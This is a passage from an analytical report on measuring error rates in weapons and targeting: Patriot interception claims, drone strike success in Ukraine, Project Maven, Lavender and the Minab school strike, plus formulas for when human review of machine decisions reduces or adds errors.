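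In February 1991, President Bush told workers at a Patriot factory that the missile had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. The figures were already being discredited when The Christian Science Monitor recalled his claim in *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992). The fullest review, *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), is by a group that began as a panel of the American Physical Society. It puts the number of Scuds engaged at about 44, with 16 over Israel and 28 over Saudi Arabia. The Army lowered its estimate of the success rate twice. GAO, Israeli officials and MIT researchers Theodore Postol and George Lewis found far less evidence of success.

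| Who | Finding |
|---|---|
| US Army, March 1991 | 96% success |
| US Army, May 1991 | 69% success |
| US Army, April 1992 | 59% success, or 26 of 44 Scuds |
| GAO, September 1992 | Strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in 9% of engagements, weaker evidence in another 16% |
| Israeli officials, 1993 | At most one successful interception over Israel |
| Postol and Lewis | No destroyed warhead in 27 to 29 engagements |

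Part of the gap comes from definitions. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) sets out the Army's categories. In a "warhead kill", the Patriot destroyed the Scud's warhead or turned it into a dud. In a "mission kill", the Patriot diverted the Scud, which then did no significant damage in the defended area. The Army's final 26 successes included four mission kills. Israeli analysts used a stricter test and counted any explosion on the ground as a failure, according to *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), which presented GAO's findings to Congress.

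The larger problem was that the Army often did not know what had happened to the warhead. Patriot units did not routinely record their radar data. A symbol appeared on the operator's screen when the Patriot's signal stopped at the expected moment of detonation, but this did not prove that a Scud was nearby. The Patriot programme's chief engineer told GAO that the fuze could go off at up to six times the distance required for a kill. The chance of a kill was then very low or zero, but the system would still record one. In effect, crews had delegated part of the assessment to a machine that could not observe the result.

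Evidence from the ground was also limited. Davis describes a draft report that the Army cited as evidence for every engagement in Saudi Arabia, although it covered only about a third of them. One engineer had gathered the data in 24 days, and he reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when soldiers had often filled the crater and removed the debris. He assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless somebody found damage, but some units had never looked for any. A photograph said to show a disabled warhead showed a fuel tank. In several cases, operators had reported destroying more warheads than there were missiles.

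The Army then revised its method. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reports that the Army lowered its claimed success rate from more than 80% to 70% in Saudi Arabia and from 50% to 40% in Israel. Hildreth told the same congressional hearing that the Army's 1991 data would support a claim of only "one warhead kill".

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reviewed the revised assessment of the Patriot's performance against Scuds. In 9% of engagements, or about four Scuds, there was strong evidence that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it. In a further 16%, computer data indicated an interception and nobody had reported damage on the ground. Patriots may have destroyed other warheads without leaving such traces, so the 9% is not a success rate.

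Postol and Lewis instead used television footage to look for failures. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993) covers 33 interception attempts by single Patriots in 18 engagements, and they later added more. News cameras record about 30 frames a second, and a Scud high in the atmosphere moves about 70 metres between frames. A Patriot's pellets are lethal only within 5 to 10 metres, so the footage can show a wide miss but cannot measure a near one. Postol and Lewis called an attempt a clear miss only if the explosion appeared at least three times as far from the Scud as the Scud moved between frames. In the version of their data that Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, 24 of 32 attempts met this test.

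In the other eight, the Patriot's explosion overlapped the image of the Scud. Two of these Scuds then grew brighter and seemed to shed more debris, as if a Patriot had damaged them. The footage still showed a flash on the ground afterwards, which Postol and Lewis interpreted as the warhead exploding. If they were right, the Patriots hit these two Scuds but did not destroy their warheads.

Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman disputed the method, arguing that its criteria "all but guarantee" that no interception could count as successful. Robert Stein was an engineer at Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer. Zimmerman had also suggested that the flashes might come from burning fuel, or from dud warheads or missile fragments striking the ground at high speed.

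Sullivan and colleagues examined such objections and rejected most of them. The objects in the footage reached the ground in about the time a warhead would take. From a height of 11 kilometres, a warhead would take about 10 seconds and an empty fuel tank 25 to 50. The flashes looked like those expected from the Scud's explosive. In the one case where the cameras followed a known dud all or almost all the way down, there was no flash.

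The two sets of results cannot both be right, because Postol and Lewis counted at least 26 failures among the engagements they could score from footage, while the Army counted 18 among all 44. Sullivan and colleagues did not remeasure the footage, and outsiders could not compare the results case by case because the Army's scores for individual Scuds were still classified. On the public evidence, the Patriots destroyed few warheads and the Army's 59% success rate is very hard to defend, but the exact number destroyed remains unknown.

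These rates don't account for how many missiles the defenders used. Crews fired 159 Patriots, about three and a half for every Scud engaged, including some at false targets. The Patriot's deputy project manager told GAO that the number fired was irrelevant to effectiveness. GAO disagreed because a defence that needs a dozen missiles to stop one Scud differs greatly from one that needs a single missile.

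### Small attack drones in Ukraine

The best-known figures for drones in Ukraine come from interviews and lack even the incomplete mission records available for 1991. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of conversations with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that automated guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that units can often achieve their aim with one or two drones per target instead of the eight or nine they needed before.

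The multiple-shot formula can test whether the two claims fit together. The table assumes that each drone succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Final approach | Success per drone | Drones sent | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted | 10% | 8 to 9 | 57% to 61% |
| Piloted | 20% | 8 to 9 | 83% to 87% |
| Automated | 70% | 1 to 2 | 70% to 91% |
| Automated | 80% | 1 to 2 | 80% to 96% |

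So the claims are compatible, but the second adds little support to the first, because anyone can estimate the average number of drones per success by dividing one by the success rate. A rate of 12% gives about eight drones, and 75% gives between one and two.

CSIS also describes the rise to a 70–80% success rate as a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits only if the starting point is 20%. From 10%, it would be a seven- to eightfold improvement. The starting point depends heavily on the pilot. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed only 10% to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30% to 50%. For those pilots, a rise to 70–80% would be a 1.4- to 2.7-fold improvement.

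It is also doubtful that drones succeed or fail independently, because one jammer can stop every piloted drone sent at the same target. Suppose that half the targets have such a jammer, and that each piloted drone has a 30% chance of success against the other half. The average success rate is then 15%, and the formula gives a 73% chance of success with eight drones. The actual chance across all targets is 47%, because no number of piloted drones will reach the jammed ones. Where jamming is common, the number of drones saved can therefore understate the value of automated guidance.

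The interviewees defined success fairly loosely, so the 70–80% figure is not a kill rate. They expected the drone to arrive within a "reasonable radius", where it would probably hit a tank or trench but not necessarily at its weakest point. One manufacturer, ZIR System, gives a precision of roughly 90 centimetres, but on a tank that distance can separate a vulnerable grate from thick armour. CSIS writes that another widely used guidance system gets the drone to the target but cannot guarantee a strike on the spot that would destroy it, although disabling the vehicle remains feasible.

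An invented example shows how much hit rates and kill rates could differ. Of 100 piloted drones, 15 hit, and nine of those destroy the target because the pilots choose their aim points well. Of 100 drones with automated guidance, 75 hit, but at less carefully chosen points, and 30 destroy the target. The hit rate has risen fivefold and the kill rate a little over threefold. A commander would still much prefer the automated drones, but would need between three and four for each target destroyed, instead of the one or two needed if every hit destroyed the target.

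Field accounts seldom give all three numbers: drones launched, drones that hit and targets destroyed. The Borysivka strike is an exception. A Ukrainian official gave Reuters strike rates of 30% to 50% in 2024, and Brave1 announced a tenfold rise in guided hits in 2026, but neither figure came with a count of targets destroyed. The official's range for piloted drones is also well above the CSIS baseline.

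The CSIS figures also come from early in Ukraine's use of drones with AI features. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, when it was building nearly two million drones a year. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the 70–80% figure, but some of those companies sell the technology, and the first units to receive it may not have been typical.

At least three things could explain the gain, and CSIS does not measure them separately. The first is resistance to jamming. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work over 200 to 300 metres, so a piloted drone often loses its link in the last seconds. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with its drones, and hills or buildings can block the signal. A drone that locks onto its target from farther away no longer needs the link.

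Automation also helps by reducing the need for skill. Soldiers can learn to use the automated functions in half an hour to a day, while flying a small attack drone by hand takes long practice. The gap between ordinary and highly skilled pilots gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the software only made every pilot as good as a highly skilled one, success would rise to 30–50%. The remaining increase to 70–80% would have to come from something other than pilot skill. This division is crude because the best pilots may also receive the hardest missions.

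Steadier aim should matter most against moving targets. CSIS reports that the signal between drone and pilot can lag by two or three seconds. A vehicle travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 20 to 30 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards where it was. Software on board reacts without that delay. The advantage is smaller against a large, fixed target. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone reportedly accounts for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, although its operators still fly most of the final approach by hand.

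## Choosing the target: identification errors by people and machines

Better guidance brings a weapon closer to its chosen target. Choosing the right target depends on an earlier sub-decision, identification, such as telling a tank from a tractor or a school. Identification errors are harder to count than misses. An air force can measure how far a bomb landed from its aim point, but to find out that a target was misidentified, someone usually has to visit the site or reopen the intelligence file.

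### Thresholds and base rates

Statisticians treat identification as a detection problem. An observer combines evidence about an object, such as its shape, heat or movements, into a score for how much it resembles a target. Software computes this score explicitly, while a person has only a rough impression. The observer treats any object that scores above a threshold as a target. Real targets tend to score higher than other objects, but the ranges overlap. For example, a tractor under a tarpaulin can look more like a tank than a well-camouflaged tank does. Raising the threshold therefore causes fewer false alarms but more missed targets.

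The value of a flag also depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything examined. Suppose a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) examines 10,000 people, of whom 200 are combatants. It finds 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 10% of the others. That makes 180 combatants and 980 civilians, so it is right about only 15.5% of the people it flags. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the civilians and still found 90% of the combatants, it would flag 98 civilians and be right about 65% of the people on its list. In general:

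Share of flags that are right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of real targets the classifier finds, and f is the share of other objects it wrongly flags.

Raising the first classifier's threshold far enough would also make 65% of its flags correct, but it would find far fewer than 90% of the combatants. The table shows how the first classifier's results change as its threshold rises, assuming the scores of combatants and civilians follow bell curves of equal width.

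| Civilians wrongly flagged | Combatants found | Combatants missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,940 (30%) | 196 | 4 | 6% |
| 980 (10%) | 180 | 20 | 15.5% |
| 98 (1%) | 119 | 81 | 55% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 60 | 140 | 86% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. The choice between rows depends on how somebody weighs missing a combatant against wrongly flagging a civilian, and on what happens to the people it flags. Some errors are acceptable in a list of people to watch but not in a list of people to bomb.

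A single accuracy figure hides all this. The classifier in the second row sorts 90% of the 10,000 people correctly, so a manufacturer could truthfully call it 90% accurate, but a program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

The same classifier's flags are far more likely to be right where real targets are common. If half the people examined were combatants, 90% of its flags would be right. Some American planners reason this way about a war with China. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, the journalist Katrina Manson explains that they expect to accept more risk from imperfect software at sea than on land, because commercial ships would have had time to leave and most of what remained would be hostile. This reasoning holds only if the civilian ships have left, and it does not apply to a city.

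### How often people misidentify targets

In August 2021, US forces killed ten civilians in a drone strike in Kabul after mistaking an aid worker for a bomber. They were not using Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for recognising objects in images. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the project, quotes a Maven team member who later claimed that the ten would have lived if the software had reached drone cameras sooner. Such software might have flagged people near the car. But the main mistake was about what the driver was doing, and it is unclear that recognising more objects would have corrected it.

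Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, has long named misidentification as one of the main causes of civilian casualties in US operations. Estimates of its share vary by investigator. In 2021 The New York Times published a review by Azmat Khan of more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of possible civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The military found that misidentification played a part in 4% of cases. The newspaper's reporters found that it was a major factor in 17% of incidents at the casualty sites they visited, and that these incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries there. The visited sites were not a random sample, but a desk review can easily miss misidentification because it may rely on the same video that misled the crew.

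These percentages describe how civilians died. They are not error rates for identification, because calculating those would also require the number of strikes on correctly identified targets. Other civilians die when a crew identifies the target correctly but fails to notice them beside it, which is a missed detection rather than a false alarm.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that autonomous weapons could identify targets more accurately than people because they lack human emotions and cognitive biases. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that nobody can make a meaningful comparison without statistics on human targeting errors, which are missing. She adds that states have not agreed on how accurate a weapon must be, and that a rate measured on one sample of data may not hold in a new situation. The lack of human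 statistics also prevents anyone from showing that people are the safer choice.

Bo also points out that the law requires an attacker not only to sort objects into classes but also to recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, and a civilian who has stopped taking part in the fighting. Many states accept that it is still difficult to train a machine to do this. Such people may look almost exactly as they did when they were lawful targets, so a system tested only on telling soldiers from civilians could score well and still fail to recognise them.

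### Project Maven and human analysts

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its staff could watch. Manson describes a case where five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. The software's first task was to mark objects on the screen.

Accounts of the early results differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that, a week after combat trials began in the Middle East, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. After they began using it with a contractor's help, more than half of its detections were still wrong. Both figures could be true of the same program. If a video contains 100 real objects, and the software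 marks 80 of them along with 90 shadows and rocks, it has found 80% of the objects, but 53% of its detections are wrong.

During one live raid, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. A missed detection in a raid can get a soldier killed, so a program with many false alarms can still be useful to a team that has time to discard them.

Maven later grew into the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built to combine satellite images, radar, phone locations and other data on one map. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina. The software scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the target, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

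The most widely quoted comparison between Maven and people comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army unit in that exercise. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for the unit's analysts. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and it did worse in other terrain.

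Bloomberg reported those figures in February 2024, so they are a poor guide to what the software can do now. They also don't measure how often the software or the analysts reported a tank where there was none. The analysts' 84% matters in its own right, because it means trained people failed on about one object in six.

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly such a figure can change. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Manson says, the algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. American staff gathered new satellite images, including some of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and had contractors retrain the software overnight. The 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing the locations of possible targets to the Ukrainians by May. It passed 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. No public count shows how many were misidentified.

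Newer official figures mostly describe speed. The head of the NGA, the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told a conference that with Maven, one unit in an exercise took minutes rather than hours to engage a target after sensing it (Breaking Defense, 2025). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that 20 people using Maven performed comparably to a targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. The NGA's page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with telling objects apart "with high accuracy". MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has set formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them Maven's. Neither page gives an error rate. The Modern War Institute at West Point (2026) judges that algorithms can exceed people in the scale at which they identify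 objects, but "not necessarily in accuracy".

Processing targets faster produces more errors if the share of wrong targets stays the same, and it leaves less time to find them. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Suppose that 1% of the targets are wrong and that 20 people check them in ten-hour shifts. At 1,000 targets a day, there are 10 errors and 12 minutes to check each target. At 5,000, there are 50 errors and less than two and a half minutes per target. Manson concludes that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

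### Target recognition on board drones

Software on a small drone has to identify objects while the drone moves, using a cheap chip and one or two cameras. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers train small models on small sets of images, which they can update quickly as the enemy changes its camouflage. The distance at which this software recognises a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions. This is a considerable advance because, with the same lens, a vehicle at two kilometres fills about 1/44 as much of the picture as it does at 300 metres.

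However, range measures only detection, and software that detects targets from far away can still raise many false alarms. CSIS's interviewees also said that the software helps against decoys that deceive the human eye. CSIS gives no false-alarm rate for this, and the rise in strike success it reports concerns navigation to a target, not recognition. In 2025, bad weather and camouflage still caused problems, and people still made the decision to attack.

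American efforts have gone less well. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones she investigated. Engineers had adapted Maven's algorithms to run on the drones and trained them on pictures of Chinese warships, which the software could sometimes recognise. She blamed the recognition itself, late deliveries, quarrels between offices and the difficulty of fitting one program to many kinds of drone.

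Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in June 2025 that Russia was using a drone, the V2U, that could search for and choose targets without an operator. Examining a captured drone can reveal its computer and software, but not how often such drones attack the wrong thing in use, and no such rate is public for the V2U. The rate would be hard to work out from evidence at the front, as the 2026 strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia illustrates. Investigators could reconstruct one attack, but to calculate an error rate they would also need to know how many objects similar drones had examined and passed over.

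### Lavender: ten per cent of what?

One of the few published error rates for a machine that identifies people comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army used a system called Lavender to score residents by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people flagged by the system and found that about 10% did not belong to either group. At its peak the list held some 37,000 names. Its length depended on the score threshold, and when officers defined a militant more broadly, the list began to include police officers and civil defence workers.

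The army rejected this account. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to verify each target independently.

If Abraham's sources described the check correctly, the 10% is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly, which would be 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. It cannot be the share of all civilians who were wrongly flagged, because Lavender reportedly covered most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and flagging a tenth of the civilians among them would have produced a list of around 200,000 names. With 3,700 errors among two million civilians, that share, the false-alarm rate, would be below 0.2%. Both figures would describe the same list, and an army could quote the smaller one to sound careful. Checking only the people Lavender flagged cannot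 reveal the share of militants it missed.

The 10% figure is also uncertain, since 30 errors in a sample of 300 people are consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 14%. The rate would apply only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample, so a broader definition later in the war would probably have raised it. These errors are also likely to fall repeatedly on the same sorts of people. Bo notes that frequent changes of phone number, combined with other signs, can lead such a system to class somebody as a combatant, but civilians who flee their homes may also change phones.

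Sources also disagree about how much the human check could correct. Bo quotes one of Abraham's sources, who described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. Such a check would remove wrongly flagged women but almost no wrongly flagged men. Kahn and colleagues consider the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". Citing 2024 reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels that its commanders accepted. The two explanations place the fault differently, but in both, people decided how much doubt to tolerate before an attack.

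### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, calls it the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

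The missiles seem to have hit what they were aimed at. Experts appointed by the United Nations concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the neighbouring compound of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian military force. The weapon's accuracy is one reason so many people in the building died.

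The school stood on land that had once belonged to that compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the compound and the two had separate entrances. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes an image from 1 December 2025, three months before the attack, showing people in front of the school. An American analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

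The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports a New York Times finding that targeting staff relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 picture, unless the staff used older images or ones too coarse to show the markings. Either way, someone who checked a recent image for a school could probably have seen the problem.

Officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that AI had contributed. Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, along with other possible targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why staff expected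 this, but described it as overreliance on the software. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

People had labeled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility when that was correct, and the label was still in the records after the site became a school. None of these accounts describes an image-recognition program mistaking the school for a barracks. Adjusting a detection threshold would not have helped, because the site would have been classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility at any setting. Reviews by analysts, lawyers and commanders add little protection if they all rely on the same outdated entry.

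Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a CNN report that the targeting systems marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some of these targets anyway, and two said that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. If the sources are right, the software did part of what Central Command staff expected of it, and the decisive error was the commanders' approval.

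By then, the Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine, though not compulsory. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* that the UN experts found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, because the United States had failed to verify the target while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. Reuters' account does not mention AI, and it gives a different reason for the attack, namely intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The experts reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports centre in Lamerd,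 which killed or injured 22 civilians. Central Command denies launching any strikes into that city, and the US State Department rejected the whole report.

The Pentagon has not published its own findings. In October 2026, officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026) reported that officials had still not stated the causes. Claims about AI's role therefore rely on what unnamed officials told reporters, although several of these officials had direct knowledge of the inquiry.

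These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate for the campaign. By late March, Central Command reported having struck about 7,800 targets. Dividing one or two known errors by that number would give a tiny rate, but only by assuming that investigators had examined the other targets and found them all correct. If someone wrongly listed an empty building as a barracks, striking it would kill no one, and the error might never be discovered.

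Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This check is also a detection task, since it has to find outdated records, and there are no public figures on how often it misses them or raises false alarms.

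## How to work out the error rate of a task shared between person and machine

A person who can overrule a machine may correct some of its errors, but may also reverse some of its correct decisions. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. Simple arithmetic shows when adding one does improve them.

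### The override formula

Suppose a machine makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an object is a military vehicle, and a person reviews each one. Let a be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person catches, and w the share of its correct decisions that the person wrongly reverses. The final decision can be wrong in two ways. Either the machine makes an error and the person misses it, which happens in a(1 − c) of cases, or the machine is right and the person reverses it, which happens in (1 − a)w. The final error rate, e, is the sum:

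e = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w

Review lowers the error rate only if the person corrects more decisions than they wrongly reverse, that is, if a·c exceeds (1 − a)·w. The table shows the results for a person who catches half of the machine's errors (c = 0.5) and wrongly reverses 2% of its correct decisions (w = 0.02). These values are illustrative, since real ones depend on the task and the reviewer.

| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 decisions | Correct decisions spoiled per 1,000 | Final error rate |
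|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 16 | 11.6% |
| 10% | 50 | 18 | 6.8% |
| 3.8% | 19 | 19 | 3.8% |
| 2% | 10 | 20 | 3.0% |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 20 | 2.2% |

The break-even point is a machine error rate of w/(c + w), here 3.8%. A reviewer who nearly halves the errors of a poor machine will add errors to one whose error rate is below this point. The final error rate stays above 2% however good the machine becomes, because the reviewer still reverses 2% of its correct decisions. A review procedure that reduced errors with an early version of the software may therefore increase them after an upgrade, even if the reviewers are just as careful.

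Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, use the same accounting for AI models that check other AI models. They took the most common answer from one model's 16 attempts at a competition mathematics question, and replaced it if enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different answer. When the further attempts came from a less accurate model and only five or six of the eight had to agree, the replacements introduced more errors than they corrected, although there were too few cases to be sure that the net effect was harmful. Further attempts by a more accurate model raised the score, but the pair never clearly beat that model working alone.

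The same comparison matters for human review. If a person working alone would get 8% of decisions wrong, having them review the machine with the 20% error rate instead would raise their error rate to 11.6%. The pair therefore has to be compared with the person alone as well as with the machine.

A commander could tell reviewers to reverse a decision only when they are very sure. This lowers w, but usually lowers c too. Ma and Zhang saw both effects when they required more agreement before replacing an answer. When the answers came from running short computer programs, requiring six matching results instead of five eliminated spoiled answers and lost few corrections. When a more accurate model helped, requiring all eight to agree instead of five cut corrections from about 9 per 100 questions to 0.5.

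### When more errors can mean less harm

The formula counts every error equally, but a rare error may be far worse than a common one. Review reduces harm, as opposed to the number of errors, if:

a × c × (harm of a machine error) > (1 − a) × w × (harm of a wrong reversal)

For the machine with a 2% error rate, the reviewer spoils about two correct decisions for each error corrected, so review is worthwhile if the machine's errors are on average more than twice as harmful as the reviewer's. If the machine were wrong only once in 1,000 decisions, its errors would have to be more than 40 times as harmful. They could easily be that much worse if the machine might bomb a school and the reviewer might let a truck escape, but they may not be aboard a warship, where wrongly stopping the defences could let a missile through.

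The errors also depend on whether the reviewer can only veto attacks or can also order them. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 attacks, 20 of them on wrong targets, and that the reviewer can only veto. With the same c and w, the reviewer vetoes 10 of the wrong attacks and about 20 of the right ones. Total errors rise from 20 to 30, but wrong attacks fall from 20 to 10. The only errors a veto can add are missed targets. If reviewers can also order attacks that the software advised against, they can add wrong attacks too, and c and w need to be measured separately for each kind of decision.

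### Reversing the right decisions

Another objection to the formula is that reviewers don't reverse decisions at random. They may notice something odd in exactly the cases where the machine is wrong. Review reduces errors only if the ratio of c to w is high enough. A machine with a 2% error rate makes 49 correct decisions for every error, so the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to reverse an error as a correct decision. The reviewer in the table is only 25 times as likely. If that reviewer wrongly reversed 0.5% of correct decisions instead of 2%, review would cut the error rate from 2% to 1.5%.

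There is some evidence that people can be selective about when to override a machine. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines decisions by child-welfare workers who saw a computer's risk score for each case. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and the workers overrode the recommendation more often when the score was badly miscalculated, apparently because they had information about the family that the computer lacked. A reviewer who has only the information the machine had would not have this advantage. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), however, cites several experiments in which people's judgments about when to depart from an algorithm were typically incorrect.

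Designers can also send people only the cases that the machine marks as doubtful. Suppose the machine with a 2% error rate marks 100 of its 1,000 decisions this way, and 15 of its 20 errors are among them. Its error rate within this group is 15%, well above the break-even point. The reviewer corrects 7.5 errors and spoils 1.7 correct decisions, which leaves about 14 errors. If the same person reviewed all 1,000 decisions, there would be about 30.

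*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) tests this idea on image grading. Having people grade the images the algorithm was least certain about gave better results than full automation or human effort alone. The gain could be lost in other tasks if the doubtful cases are also harder for people, which would lower c and raise w. It could also be lost if the machine is confident but wrong, because nobody would then review the decision.

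### Two detectors with two thresholds

Detection theory explains what c and w in the override formula depend on. A shared task has two thresholds, the machine's and the one the person applies to their own impression of the evidence. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the person and the alarm in flight decks, power plants and automated factories as two imperfect, partly correlated detectors. They found that designers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the best results for the alarm alone, and that this is not the best setting for the alarm and the person together.

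Testing a detector alone can give a misleading picture of how well it will work with an operator, partly because the operator's time is limited. In an invented example, 20 real dangers occur during a shift, and the operator has time to check 50 alarms. A sensitive detector picks up 19 of the dangers but also gives 200 false alarms. If the operator checks 50 of these 219 alarms at random, they will find about four real dangers. A less sensitive detector picks up only 16 dangers but gives 30 false alarms, so the operator can check all 46 alarms and find all 16 dangers. A test of the detectors alone could favour the sensitive one because it misses fewer dangers.

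The person's threshold should also depend on the machine's output. They should need less evidence of their own to treat an object as a danger when a reliable machine raises an alarm, and more when it doesn't. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people do this. Sixty students judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths of defective and intact items overlapped. A red or green light showed how a computer aid had classified the item.

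In the experiment, 40% of the items were defective. A red light from the better of two aids raised the probability of a defect to 82%, and a green light lowered it to 9%. Given the points at stake, students should have rejected an item after a red light unless its length was at least seven times as likely for an intact item as for a defective one, and accepted an item after a green light unless its length was at least seven times as likely for a defective item as for an intact one. Students who were poor judges of length moved their threshold in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have.

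The next table gives the results as sensitivities. Sensitivity is the distance between the average scores of defective and intact items, measured in standard deviations. With a threshold midway between the two averages, a sensitivity of 1 means sorting 69% of items correctly, and 2.3 means about 87%.

| Person alone | Aid alone | Best possible together | Achieved together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
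| 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

A student and an aid together did better than either alone only when the two were equally good. A weak student with a strong aid could at best match the aid, and in practice did worse, so those students would have scored higher by ignoring the rectangles and following the aid's light. The task was artificial, and experts with other sources of information may contribute more, but the result is a problem for any rule that relies on a person to supervise a machine that is much better at the task.

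Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), such overseers may miss signs of a problem because the interface is badly designed or because they lack time, attention or training. Moving the threshold does not help with this. If nothing on the screen distinguishes right decisions from wrong ones, a person who reverses more decisions to catch more errors will reverse right decisions at the same rate as wrong ones.

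### Errors with a shared cause

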